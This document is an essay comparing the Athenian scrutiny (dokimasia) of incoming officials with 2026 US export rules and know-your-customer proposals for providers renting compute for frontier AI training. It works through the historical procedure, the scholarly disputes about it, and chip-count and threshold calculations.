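# The Athenian scrutiny of officials as a precedent for identity and eligibility checks on frontier AI training and large compute clusters

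## The two kinds of check and what a precedent can show

Dokimasia, or scrutiny, was the examination that classical Athens gave every man chosen for public office before he took up the post. The opening question was "Who is your father, and from which deme?", in the translation that the historian Todd quotes in *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia*. A deme was a local district in which citizens registered, and a man inherited his deme from his father.

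In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, made a similar question central to the trade in computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and the firms that sell them advanced AI chips to find out where a customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, have their headquarters. If either is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and the customer wants a large amount of computing power, the supplier will usually need a licence.

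Both questions concern origin, and both are asked before the person takes office or the company obtains computing power. In Athens descent was itself a qualification, since only citizens could hold office. Officials applying the export rule cannot directly observe who will end up benefiting from the computing power, so they use the location of a company's head office as a proxy.

### Officials in Athens

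Citizens were a minority of the people in Athens. From the middle of the fifth century BC, a citizen needed an Athenian father and mother, and only men could vote or hold office. Slaves and resident foreigners could do neither, however long their families had lived there.

The city kept no central register of citizens. At eighteen a young man presented himself to his father's deme, whose members voted on whether to enrol him. The fullest account of the process is in Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, though a pupil may have written it. The historian Rhodes places the work in Aristotle's school in the later 330s BC, with revisions in the 320s. If the deme rejected a young man as not free-born, he could appeal to a court. The city sold him as a slave if he lost, and the deme had to enrol him if he won. The Council, a body of 500 citizens who served for a year, then examined the new recruits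 and, according to the *Athenian Constitution*, fined the deme's members if they had enrolled anyone under age.

A man's standing rested largely on the word of people who knew his family, and he could lose it the same way. In the mid-fourth century the city told every deme to review its members, and the deme of Halimous voted out Euxitheos. His opponents had pointed to his father's strange accent and his mother's job in the marketplace, and he had to argue before a jury to get his citizenship back. Athenians also referred to one another by deme, according to Aristotle, so the opening question at the scrutiny was something like a request for a surname and a home address together.

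Athens chose most officials by lot. Greek writers regarded the lot as democratic and election as oligarchic, because voters tend to favour the rich and the well known. A draw gave every eligible candidate the same chance and left little reason to canvass, but it could also select someone incompetent or hostile to the democracy. Athenians limited the damage such a person could do by keeping most terms to a year and giving most jobs to boards, commonly of ten men. They elected their generals and some other officials whose work required particular skill.

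The scrutiny took place after an official was selected and before his term began, so the examiners could only confirm or reject him. The outgoing Council examined the incoming one. The nine archons, senior officials also chosen by lot, went before the Council and then a court, while other officials went only before a court. A rejected candidate lost the post, and Todd finds no evidence of any further penalty.

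### Compute and the companies that rent it out

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale yet used. A compute provider is a company that rents out processing power from its data centres, usually through the cloud, so a customer can use thousands of chips without owning any.

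*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the fullest early case for checking the customers of compute providers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking and require the seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Ownership matters because almost anyone can form a company, and a genuine certificate of incorporation may not show who is behind it. Banks therefore look for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. When the paper appeared, US cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting advanced AI compute from them. Export controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese firms but not those firms' remote use of the same chips.

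One reason to check at this point, rather than when a developer releases a finished model, is that there are few suppliers. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips, and US firms dominate both chip design and the cloud business, so a rule in one country covers much of the market. A cluster big enough for frontier training is also hard to hide, because it fills very large buildings and draws a great deal of electricity, although an operator can also link several smaller sites and run them as one.

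Compute is also countable. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert into a total number of arithmetic operations. (The unit is the FLOP, one operation.) The sum is simple:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip × share of capacity actually used

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of capacity. The provider knows the number of chips, their speed and the duration from its own records. It may have to estimate how much of the capacity was used, and if it assumes full use it gets a ceiling of about 8 × 10^25. An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable for telling a frontier developer from a university laboratory, but more of a problem for a customer just under a legal threshold.

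Egan and Heim also point out that a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped. They acknowledge several difficulties. Training methods become more efficient, so any threshold has to change over time. A customer might split its work across several providers so that each receives only a modest order, and providers would have to share information to catch this. Checks on customers also don't cover a developer that runs its own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their own use, which would be quite different from an outside check.

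### Identity, eligibility and licensing

In the modern debate, "KYC" often covers three separate acts. Verifying identity means establishing who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Judging eligibility means deciding whether that kind of customer may have the service at all. Licensing means permitting a particular transaction or activity, usually case by case and often with conditions.

Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur asks to rent 20,000 chips for three months. The provider checks and learns that the start-up is real, that its directors are who they claim to be, and that it belongs to a company with headquarters in Shenzhen. These facts establish the start-up's identity, but whether a Shenzhen parent counts against it is a question of eligibility, which depends on a criterion that a government has chosen. Even that criterion may not settle the matter, because the Bureau of Industry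 and Security reviews licence applications under its new rule one at a time and exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. The same start-up might need a licence to train a large model but not for a commercial recommender system.

Each of these acts can fail even when the others succeed. A front company can defeat an identity check. A badly chosen criterion can let the wrong customers through even when they all answer truthfully. A licence holder can do something other than what it described. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the control also applies to later changes of use, and this risk is presumably the reason. Evidence about one of the three acts is therefore weak evidence about the other two. For example, an experiment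 showing that banks fail to identify their customers would not show that headquarters location is a poor test of risk, and if it is a poor test, better passport scanning would not fix it.

Egan and Heim's "know your customer" scheme is much broader than its name may suggest, though that is not a flaw in the proposal. Providers would verify their clients and report those that match a high-risk profile set by the government. They would also refuse entities of concern, which is an eligibility rule. Egan and Heim also suggest that the provider could act as a checkpoint for future regulation of the models themselves, which comes close to licensing.

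Ownership and headquarters are also easy to confuse, though a beneficial owner is a person and an ultimate parent is a company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's advice from before the November rule, told chip exporters to trace beneficial ownership to find where a customer's corporate structure has its headquarters. The tracing is the identity check, and the location of the headquarters decides whether the exporter needs a licence. Ownership and headquarters could point to different countries for a company in Singapore whose main shareholder is a Chinese citizen.

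In Athens, enrolment in the deme settled who a man was and whether he was a citizen. The scrutiny rechecked some of this and also tested whether he was eligible for office. Passing it gave a man the whole of his office for the year and approved no particular act, so it did not resemble a licence. Enrolment is closer to modern KYC than the scrutiny is in one respect, because the applicant's own deme did the checking and the Council fined it for some of its mistakes.

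Historians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how much judgement the scrutiny involved, as Todd describes. James Headlam, writing in 1891, thought it dealt only with legal capacity and compared it to having to produce a birth certificate. Georg Busolt thought it remedied the drawbacks of selection by lot by giving Athenians a chance to remove unsuitable men. Busolt's explanation does not easily account for the scrutiny of elected officials. Headlam's does not easily explain why, after the formal questions, the presiding magistrate asked whether anyone wished to accuse the candidate and set no limit on the subject. Headlam wrote just before scholars published the papyrus text that records this invitation. Todd is closer to Headlam in taking the formal questions as a description of what it meant to be a citizen, but thinks Headlam neglects the accusations. On that reading, the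 Athenians attached an open-ended hearing about suitability to a fairly narrow test of status.

### The uses and risks of the comparison

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that binds a later court or at least carries weight with it. Athenian practice has no such authority today, but it can still be useful as evidence. How much that evidence needs to show depends on how it is used.

The least demanding use of a precedent is to show that something can be done. Athens examined 500 councillors and several hundred other officials every year, and Todd notes that it had no board of examiners to prepare the cases, although it did have boards to prepare the audits that officials faced after their terms. This shows that checking every entrant does not always require a large professional staff. It does not show that the checks kept bad men out of office, and a regulator cannot assume that it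 could manage without such a staff in a market where the customers are companies on other continents.

Treating Athens as a model to copy requires much more, because whatever made the procedure work there must also be present here. A candidate proved his parentage by calling witnesses, and relatives and fellow demesmen could vouch for it from long acquaintance. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a holding company registered last month, so a regulator who borrowed the question about origin would need another way to check the answer.

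Using a precedent as a warning takes less evidence than using it as a model, because it is enough to show how a check went wrong and that the same thing could happen again. The part of the Athenian scrutiny that might serve as a warning is the open invitation to accuse candidates. In the surviving speeches for scrutinies by Lysias, a professional speechwriter, the argument is almost entirely about what the candidate did during the civil war of 404/3 BC rather than the official questions. This is a reason to ask whether a modern eligibility check could also be used to settle political scores, but the speeches don't show how likely that is.

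No published work appears to link dokimasia with AI or with rules on compute. The nearest is probably Ober and Tasioulas's *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), which argues that Aristotle's ethics offers the best framework for thinking about AI. Much more has been written about how comparisons influence AI policy. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from brains to nuclear weapons, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Maas does not want policymakers to give up analogies, and doubts that they could. On this view, an analogy is more or less suitable for a given purpose, never simply wrong. But when people forget that they chose an analogy, they overlook other possible comparisons or credit the new thing with features that belong only to the old one.

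One of Maas's examples concerns the disclosure of dangerous findings. In computer security, publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders, because they can patch the software. People who apply that lesson to AI research may miss that a society's weaknesses are harder to fix. Maas also cites a 2011 study in which a metaphor shifted opinion but did not change the majority view. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies resembling public health, though a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order.

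Comparisons between institutions carry assumptions in the same way. Maas observes that when people propose an atomic energy agency for AI, they tacitly liken AI to nuclear material. Comparing a compute customer with an Athenian archon likens renting chips to holding public office. The comparison has some merit if frontier training really does put the public at risk. But the city chose an archon by lot to exercise its power, whereas a customer decides for itself to pay for a commercial service. Someone who sees compute as an ordinary business input will think it misplaced to scrutinise buyers for fitness, and the Athenian example gives that person no reason to think otherwise.

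Athenians used the verb *dokimazein* for examining officials, but also for checking cavalrymen and their horses, disabled men who claimed a pension, and silver coins. Under a law of 375/4 BC, a public slave tested the coins. Todd suspects that Athenians thought of these procedures as several institutions that shared a vocabulary rather than a single institution. *AI Vetting*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, discusses whether the US government should vet AI models and looks for precedents. The government would be examining a product, so the coin test is a better guide than the hearing of an archon.

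## What Athenian law asked of officials before they took office

The only full account of a scrutiny concerns the nine archons. In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle describes their hearing step by step and quotes much of what the presiding magistrate said. The procedure was already about a century old when he wrote, since Gagliardi's *Athenian Dokimasiai* traces it back to about 430 BC at the latest.

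### The hearing of an archon

Each of Athens's ten tribes supplied one man a year for this group. Three of the archons had their own titles: the Archon; the King, who managed the ancestral sacrifices; and the Polemarch, whose post had begun as a military command. The other six, the thesmothetai, decided on which days the courts sat and which magistrates used them. The tenth man was their clerk.

The magistrate first asked the candidate for the names of his father, father's father, mother and mother's father, and for the demes of his father and mother's father. Todd explains that the magistrate had no need to ask for the other two relatives' demes, because women had none and the father's father had the same deme as his son.

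The magistrate then asked whether the candidate had a cult of Apollo as god of his ancestors and of Zeus as god of the household, and where the shrines were. He also asked whether the family had tombs and where they were. Lying about a location was riskier than lying in answer to a yes-or-no question, because neighbours could go and look. The last three questions were whether the candidate treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the campaigns required of him.

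The magistrate then told the candidate to call witnesses to these facts. After they appeared, the magistrate asked, "Does anyone wish to accuse this man?" If someone did, the accuser spoke, the candidate replied and the examiners voted, by show of hands in the Council and by ballot in a court. If nobody accused him, they voted at once.

All of this seems to have happened at a single sitting. Todd finds no sign that a candidate could ask for an adjournment. The lack of one would have favoured the accuser, who could prepare a speech while the candidate had to improvise, though a candidate who expected trouble could pay a speechwriter beforehand. Todd's colleague Michael Gagarin suspects that the Athenians must have had some way to postpone contested cases. Todd doubts that they designed their procedure to suit candidates who wanted to hire speechwriters.

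When nobody accused a candidate, one man used to cast a token vote on behalf of everyone, but by the time Aristotle wrote, all the jurors had to vote. Aristotle explains that a crooked candidate might have got rid of his accusers before the hearing, and a full vote meant that the jurors could still reject him.

Under the old rule, a candidate whom nobody accused was apparently as good as approved, whatever the magistrate had asked him. Under the new one, jurors could reject him, though they would have had to judge him by his answers, his witnesses and whatever they had heard about him in the city. The historian Rihll takes the reform as a sign that the Athenians wanted the scrutiny to be a serious test. Todd thinks that a moral panic or a single scandal would explain it equally well. On either view, the reformers thought that an accuser could be bought off or frightened away, and that this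 was a weakness in a procedure that relied on volunteers.

A successful candidate stood on a stone where the pieces of the sacrificial victims lay and swore to carry out his office justly and according to the laws, and to take no presents on account of it. If he did take any, he was to dedicate a golden statue. He repeated the oath on the Acropolis and then took up his post.

### Council, courts and appeal

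The archons had two hearings, first before the Council and then before a court. Their clerk had only the court hearing, as did the two assessors whom the Archon, the King and the Polemarch each chose. The outgoing Council also had to examine its 500 successors. Even at five minutes each, those hearings would have taken more than forty hours, so most must have been short and uncontested.

The Council's rejection of a candidate was once final, but by Aristotle's day the candidate could appeal to a court. This change was part of a wider shift of power from the Council to the courts. Aristotle tells how the Council condemned a man named Lysimachus to death. He was already sitting with the executioner when a citizen called Eumelides rescued him, arguing that only a court could put a citizen to death. A court acquitted Lysimachus, and the people took away the Council's power to execute, imprison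 or fine on its own authority.

Historians disagree about which officials had a second hearing in court. Todd thinks it was compulsory for archons, while Gagliardi leans towards the view that only men whom the Council had rejected went to court. Aristotle's statement that archons were examined "both in the Council and again in the law-court" supports Todd's view. Aristotle also seems to give rejected councillors an appeal, but Gagliardi is not convinced that councillors ever went before a court. Feyel suggests that councillors gained this appeal some time after about 394 BC, because two speeches that Lysias wrote for their hearings contain no hint of a further stage.

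Jurors had the final say over almost every official but did not undergo scrutiny themselves. They had to be over thirty, free of debt to the state and in possession of their civic rights. The city acted against ineligible jurors only after they had sat. Todd cites the case of Pyrrhus, whom the Athenians reportedly executed for sitting on a jury while he owed the state money. Kierstead (2017) points out in *Associations and Institutions in Athenian Citizenship Procedures* that jurors also did not face the audit that other public servants underwent at the end of their terms.

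### Elected officials and the thirty-day rule

The Athenians examined elected officials as well as those chosen by lot, although the need was more obvious with the lot, which could pick anybody. The elected officials included the generals and cavalry commanders, the treasurer of the military funds and the superintendent of the water supply.

The politician Aeschines relied on this rule when he prosecuted Ctesiphon, in a speech translated on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts. Ctesiphon had proposed a crown for Demosthenes, who was then in charge of rebuilding the city walls and had not yet submitted his accounts. Aeschines expected the defence to argue that the walls were a commission and not an office, so the rules for officials did not apply. He answered that the law's definition of officials covered everyone the people elected, the superintendents of public works, anyone who managed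 state business for more than thirty days and anyone who presided over a court. All of them could hold office only "after approval by the court". Aeschines added that men chosen by lot were not exempt either.

In a later passage, also on Perseus, Aeschines answered the argument that Demosthenes had not become commissioner of the walls by popular election or by lot. He replied that those methods of appointment covered only one of the law's three classes of officer. He said the other two depended on the work a man did and how long it lasted, so a politician could not escape the scrutiny by renaming the job. Aeschines needed a broad definition to win his case, so his reading calls for caution. But he had the clerk read the law to the jury, and Aristotle separately confirms that both elected officials and those chosen by lot were examined.

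### Requirements for particular offices

The questions Aristotle lists were common across offices, and some offices had further conditions. Gagliardi has collected the further conditions from speeches and other works that mention them in passing.

Some requirements concerned property. The early lawgiver Solon had divided citizens into four classes according to what their land produced. On paper, members of the lowest class, the thetes, could not hold any office, and the treasurers of Athena had to come from the highest class, whose land yielded at least 500 measures a year. Pollux, who compiled a dictionary under the Roman Empire, includes what looks like a question about property class in his version of the archons' hearing.

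A councillor had to be at least thirty. The official called the King had to have married a citizen who was a virgin when they married. Gagliardi finds this rule in a speech preserved among those of Demosthenes, and adds that a King who had not made such a marriage had to promise to make one. The reason was probably religious, because the King's wife went through a ceremonial marriage to the god Dionysus.

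According to the orator Dinarchus, generals had to own land in Attica, the territory of Athens, and have legitimate children. Some scholars think the land requirement was meant to give generals a personal stake in defending the territory. Aristotle credits Draco, in the seventh century BC, with a similar rule that a general needed property worth a hundred minas, free of debt, and a legitimate child over ten years old. Aristotle's account cannot be right as it stands, because Athens had no generals until late in the sixth century. Gagliardi suspects that both passages reflect an old rule that the Athenians had stopped applying by Dinarchus's time but never repealed.

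Athenian law also did not allow anyone who had prostituted himself to hold any office, whether filled by lot or by election, according to a law Aeschines quotes in *Against Timarchus* (346 BC). Prostitution is not in Aristotle's list of questions. Gagliardi thinks an accuser could raise it after the questions, which seems likely, as the magistrate had just invited accusations of any kind. On this view, the rules for officials dated from different periods, and no single statute contained them all.

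None of these conditions tested skill. The magistrate did not ask a future treasurer whether he could keep accounts, or a future general whether he had ever commanded troops. He asked every candidate, including the general, whether he had done his military service. The Athenians left ability to the elections, but they were inconsistent about which posts to fill that way. In Aristotle's time they elected the clerk whose only duty was to read documents aloud to the Council and the Assembly. They drew lots for the clerk in charge of the public records, a post they had once filled by electing someone distinguished and trustworthy.

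### Other checks with the same name

When the Athenians wanted to test quality or ability, they used a different kind of dokimasia. Gagliardi follows Feyel in separating technical and financial checks from political ones. Todd finds the division a little too neat, but it shows how unusual the hearing of an official was.

The Council also examined the cavalry. Ten elected commissioners listed the new recruits. The Council excused any recruit who swore that he was physically unfit or could not afford to serve, then voted on whether each of the others was suitable. It inspected the horses too. An owner who kept a good horse in poor condition lost his fodder allowance, and a horse that shied or could not keep up was branded on the jaw with a wheel and rejected. The Council also examined disabled men who claimed a pension of two obols a day. It examined them again, probably every year, because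 a man might recover or come into money. Officials passed the scrutiny once for each post and did not have to repeat it during their term.

Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC* gives an English text of Nikophon's law, under which a specialist tested coins. He was a public slave who sat among the tables in the marketplace every day. If a coin had a core of bronze or lead, he cut it through on the spot and it became the property of the Mother of the Gods. Sellers had to accept any coin he approved, and a seller who refused lost whatever he was selling that day. The law also provided for a second tester at Piraeus, the port, and required the Council to buy a slave for the job if it could not find one among those the city already owned. A tester who failed to turn up, or did not test as the law required, received fifty lashes, whereas jurors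 were not flogged for approving a bad archon.

The nearest thing to a check on a business customer is in a tax law, published in English by Attic Inscriptions Online as *Law on grain tax from Lemnos, Imbros and Skyros, 374/3 BC*. Contractors bought the right to collect grain tax on three islands and undertook to ship the grain to Athens at their own risk. The city sold the contracts in portions of 500 medimnoi (one medimnos is about fifty litres) and asked for no advance payment apart from sales taxes and auction fees. For each portion, the contractor had to name two guarantors for the Council to approve. The city would have depended heavily on these men if a contractor failed to deliver. The law requires them to be creditworthy, but it mentions no other quality and sets out no questions for them.

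Public speakers, by contrast, were checked after they had spoken. Any citizen with full rights could address the Assembly without first passing a test, but Aeschines cites a law that barred four kinds of men from speaking: those who beat their parents or failed to support and house them, those who had missed military service or thrown away their shields, those who had prostituted themselves, and those who had squandered an inheritance. If such a man spoke anyway, any qualified citizen could challenge him to a scrutiny before a court.

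Aeschines used this law against Timarchus, who had been speaking in public for years and was about to help prosecute Aeschines. The court found against Timarchus. Aeschines admitted his motive, telling the jury that "very often private enmities correct public abuses". The procedure gave a speaker's enemies a reason to check his eligibility, but a disqualified man could go on speaking until an enemy was willing to take him to court. The historian MacDowell thinks that a challenger probably risked a penalty if he dropped the case or brought it frivolously. No source records a similar risk for someone who accused an official at his scrutiny.

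### The dispute over purpose

Athenian law on penalties supports Headlam's view that the scrutiny dealt only with legal capacity. The Athenians punished mistreatment of parents, failure to serve in the army and unpaid debts to the state with atimia, the loss of citizen rights. Questions about these matters, including the seemingly moral one about how a candidate treated his parents, therefore in effect tested whether he had done anything that legally disqualified him.

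The open invitation to accuse remains the weak point. Headlam thought political attacks on candidates were an abuse that arose after two oligarchic coups near the end of the fifth century. Todd once firmly agreed but has since moved away from this view a little. He now suggests that in the years after the civil war, perhaps nobody knew whether political accusations were legitimate, because nobody had thought the matter through.

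Busolt saw the scrutiny as a way of removing unsuitable men, and even after the papyrus of the *Athenian Constitution* came to light, he argued that a candidate still had to answer for his whole life. The Greek vocabulary is evidence against this view. Todd observes that Aristotle uses the word for "suitable", *epitedeios*, of cavalrymen and never of officials. Lexicographers do apply it to officials, but they wrote centuries later. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus thought that examiners ought to choose the most suitable candidates, but he was recommending a policy for well-run cities, not describing Athens. English translations can also mislead. Kenyon's version of Aristotle has the Council rejecting candidates "as unsuitable", and Todd notes that another translator, Bonner, elsewhere added much the same phrase to a verb that simply means "reject".

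Busolt's best evidence may be Aristotle's explanation of the full vote. Aristotle says the jurors needed to be able to stop a man who was "crooked" (Rhodes's translation) or "unprincipled" (Kenyon's). Neither word describes a legal status. But Aristotle may have meant only that the man was crooked enough to buy off his accusers.

Adeleye argued in 1983 that the examiners judged private morals as well as public conduct. One of the two main passages supporting this is in a speech by Lysias, whose client told the Council that a candidate should account for his whole life. Todd points out that this principle suited the client, who had an awkward civil-war record but a good military one. The other passage is in a speech by Dinarchus attacking the politician Aristogeiton, which puts "personal character" first in a list of the things examiners asked about. Hashiba objects that a speaker attacking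 a man's character had every reason to put it first. Gagliardi reads the phrase as a heading for the familiar questions that follow, about parents, campaigns, tombs and taxes.

The law on prostitution supports Adeleye's view better, since it concerned private behaviour and applied to every office. Gagliardi asks why a man whom the law would have barred from speaking should have passed the scrutiny for office, and it is hard to think of a reason. But the law made prostitution a fixed disqualification, like a debt to the state, so Headlam could have accepted it without changing his view.

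Hashiba, Todd and Gagliardi all hold, though with different emphases, that the examiners were concerned with a man's standing as a citizen. Todd reads the questions as describing a citizen who had inherited his place from his parents, honoured them for it and fought for the city. Gagliardi accepts that the examiners could consider a man's way of life, but only as a sign of how he would behave in office. The view that they were examining civic standing explains the questions better than the rival theories do, because it accounts for those about shrines and tombs, which had no bearing on competence and were not required by criminal law.

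It is less helpful with the accusations. A determined accuser could present almost any vice as a danger to the city, and then Gagliardi's position would differ little in practice from Adeleye's. Under either, the jurors could hear about a candidate's drinking, for example, and the positions would differ only on why it was relevant. Athenian jurors gave no reasons for their votes, so even a complete list of verdicts would not settle the question.

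### Law and practice

The second half of the *Athenian Constitution*, which includes the scrutiny, is probably good evidence for the form of the procedure. Kierstead, drawing on Rhodes, thinks it may rest on laws then in force and on what the author had seen for himself. Its omissions are harder to interpret. In Aristotle's account of how young men enrolled, the court considers only free status and the Council only age. Rhodes guessed that both bodies considered both points. Kierstead replies that a competent author would have mentioned this, and that no other source contradicts Aristotle. That reasoning fails for the scrutiny of officials. Other sources supply conditions that Aristotle leaves out, so his silence about a rule is weak evidence that Athens had no such rule.

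The rules also don't show how often anyone took up the invitation to accuse, or what share of candidates failed. Aristogeiton is one of the few men known to have failed. Dinarchus reports that a court rejected him as a superintendent of the port market, and Demosthenes, in *Against Aristogeiton I*, also reminds a jury that it had disqualified him from an office he had drawn by lot. Both speeches were hostile, but inventing a public verdict in front of Athenian jurors would have been rash. His enemies alleged that he owed money to the state, which was a legal bar to office. The jurors may have rejected him for that reason, or simply because they disliked him.

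Aristotle comes closest to describing how the rules worked in practice when he explains why they changed. He says the demes used to sell the posts for which they drew lots, so the Athenians moved most of those draws to the tribes. The demes still chose councillors, so a man could perhaps still buy his way into the draw for the Council, which examined the archons. The Council had also once judged the designs for public buildings and for the robe of Athena, but this work was given to a jury after people decided that the Council was playing favourites.

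Some Athenian laws remained in force but were no longer applied. Aristotle notes that the penalty for digging up a sacred olive tree was still death, although nobody brought such cases any more. The property qualifications for office were also ignored. A poor man chosen by lot became a treasurer of Athena despite Solon's law. Officials still asked candidates which class they belonged to, but "no one would think of saying that he belonged to the Thetes", the lowest class.

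## What current rules and proposals ask of compute buyers and AI developers

The US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice. Following an executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "super intelligence" (SI) where almost everyone else writes "artificial intelligence", but the rule is about ordinary AI chips and the models that developers train and run on them.

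### The November 2026 rule

The new control on data centres is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre supplying a significant amount of computing power to covered customers. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Group D:5, the places under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The access can be "direct or indirect", so the rule applies even if a reseller stands between the data centre and the customer.

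The licence formally covers the movement of chips, not the rental of computing power, probably because of BIS's past advice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, so Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS qualified its position in May 2025, when it warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer's training run would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule goes much further, though Wiley Rein thinks it narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

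Export controls can still apply to chips after they are installed, because the regulations define a transfer to include a change in an item's use or user within the same foreign country. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Under this definition, the data centre has made a transfer and needs a licence, even though the chips haven't left the building. Morrison Foerster add that this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale.

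BIS has given data centres that were already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would mainly threaten their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centres.

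The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company has consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. BIS's long-standing "Know Your Customer" guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind", but lets them take a customer's word if nothing looks suspicious. The November rule seems to expect more, because BIS says that exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

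This has to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, which is a wider inquiry than the licence test itself. A Chinese investor with 30 per cent of a Dubai company would not by himself make a licence necessary, but the supplier would still have to find out about him. (Another rule, on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, would have made ownership count for more, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put it off until at least 9 November 2026.)

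Morrison Foerster explains that this rule considers what an exporter knew at the time of the transaction. An exporter that made proper inquiries but was deceived has therefore not broken it. The exporter relies on the data centre for information about customers, the data centre may rely on a reseller, and the reseller relies on the customer. One false answer from the customer could therefore leave everyone else in the chain without the relevant knowledge.

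The location of a company's headquarters can also work in its favour. The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be sent on elsewhere. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives reports on the shipments, which Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) describes as monthly. If an American company and a Singaporean one ordered the same chips for use in Singapore, only the Singaporean company's supplier would need a licence.

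All this is meant to protect the existing controls on chip exports. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says companies should not be able to get round those controls by using data centres in third countries. It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

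### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export controls. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, which AI developers have used widely since 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A data centre would therefore need about 760 H100s to exceed the threshold.

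Suppose a customer uses those 760 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40 per cent of their capacity:

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a substantial training run, but far from the largest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A customer with 760 H100s would have needed about five months to do the same amount of training. V3 was close to the frontier when it was released but is now well behind it.

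Other laws set thresholds based on the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), while California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26.

| Threshold | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Time 760 H100s would take |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (BIS) | 760, however long they run | None |
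| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | About 3,250 | About 385 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | About 32,500 | About 10.5 years |

BIS's threshold is based on computing speed, whereas the European and Californian ones are based on total operations, so they can rank customers differently. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend would appear to cross the BIS threshold after doing only about 5 × 10^22 operations. One that rents 700 for a year would stay below it and could do almost 9 × 10^24. A supplier can apply a speed threshold when the customer signs the contract, but nobody can be sure of the total until the training has finished. A speed threshold also covers customers who want the chips to run a finished model, and BIS says it is concerned about running models as well as training them.

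With each new generation, it takes fewer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so five racks, a small part of a modern data centre, are enough to exceed it.

BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay under the threshold merely by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Three linked sites with 300 H100s each would count as one site with about 14.2 million TPP. Without the links, each would have about 4.7 million and none would be covered. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve customers from the listed countries separate from their other chips.

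It may also matter whether BIS counts several small customers together. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS counts customers together, a data centre could need a licence because of ten Chinese clients with 80 H100s each, even though none of them could train anything near the frontier. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power among the issues companies should consider commenting on. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

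### From a proposal to an export control

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in 2023 to close the same gap in the export controls and to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI. Compute providers would check who owned their larger customers, record how much compute each of those customers used, report the high-risk ones, and watch for attempts to stay below the threshold for checks. The threshold would be high enough to leave most AI developers alone. Egan and Heim wanted the government to work out the details with industry and build up enough expertise to enforce the scheme.

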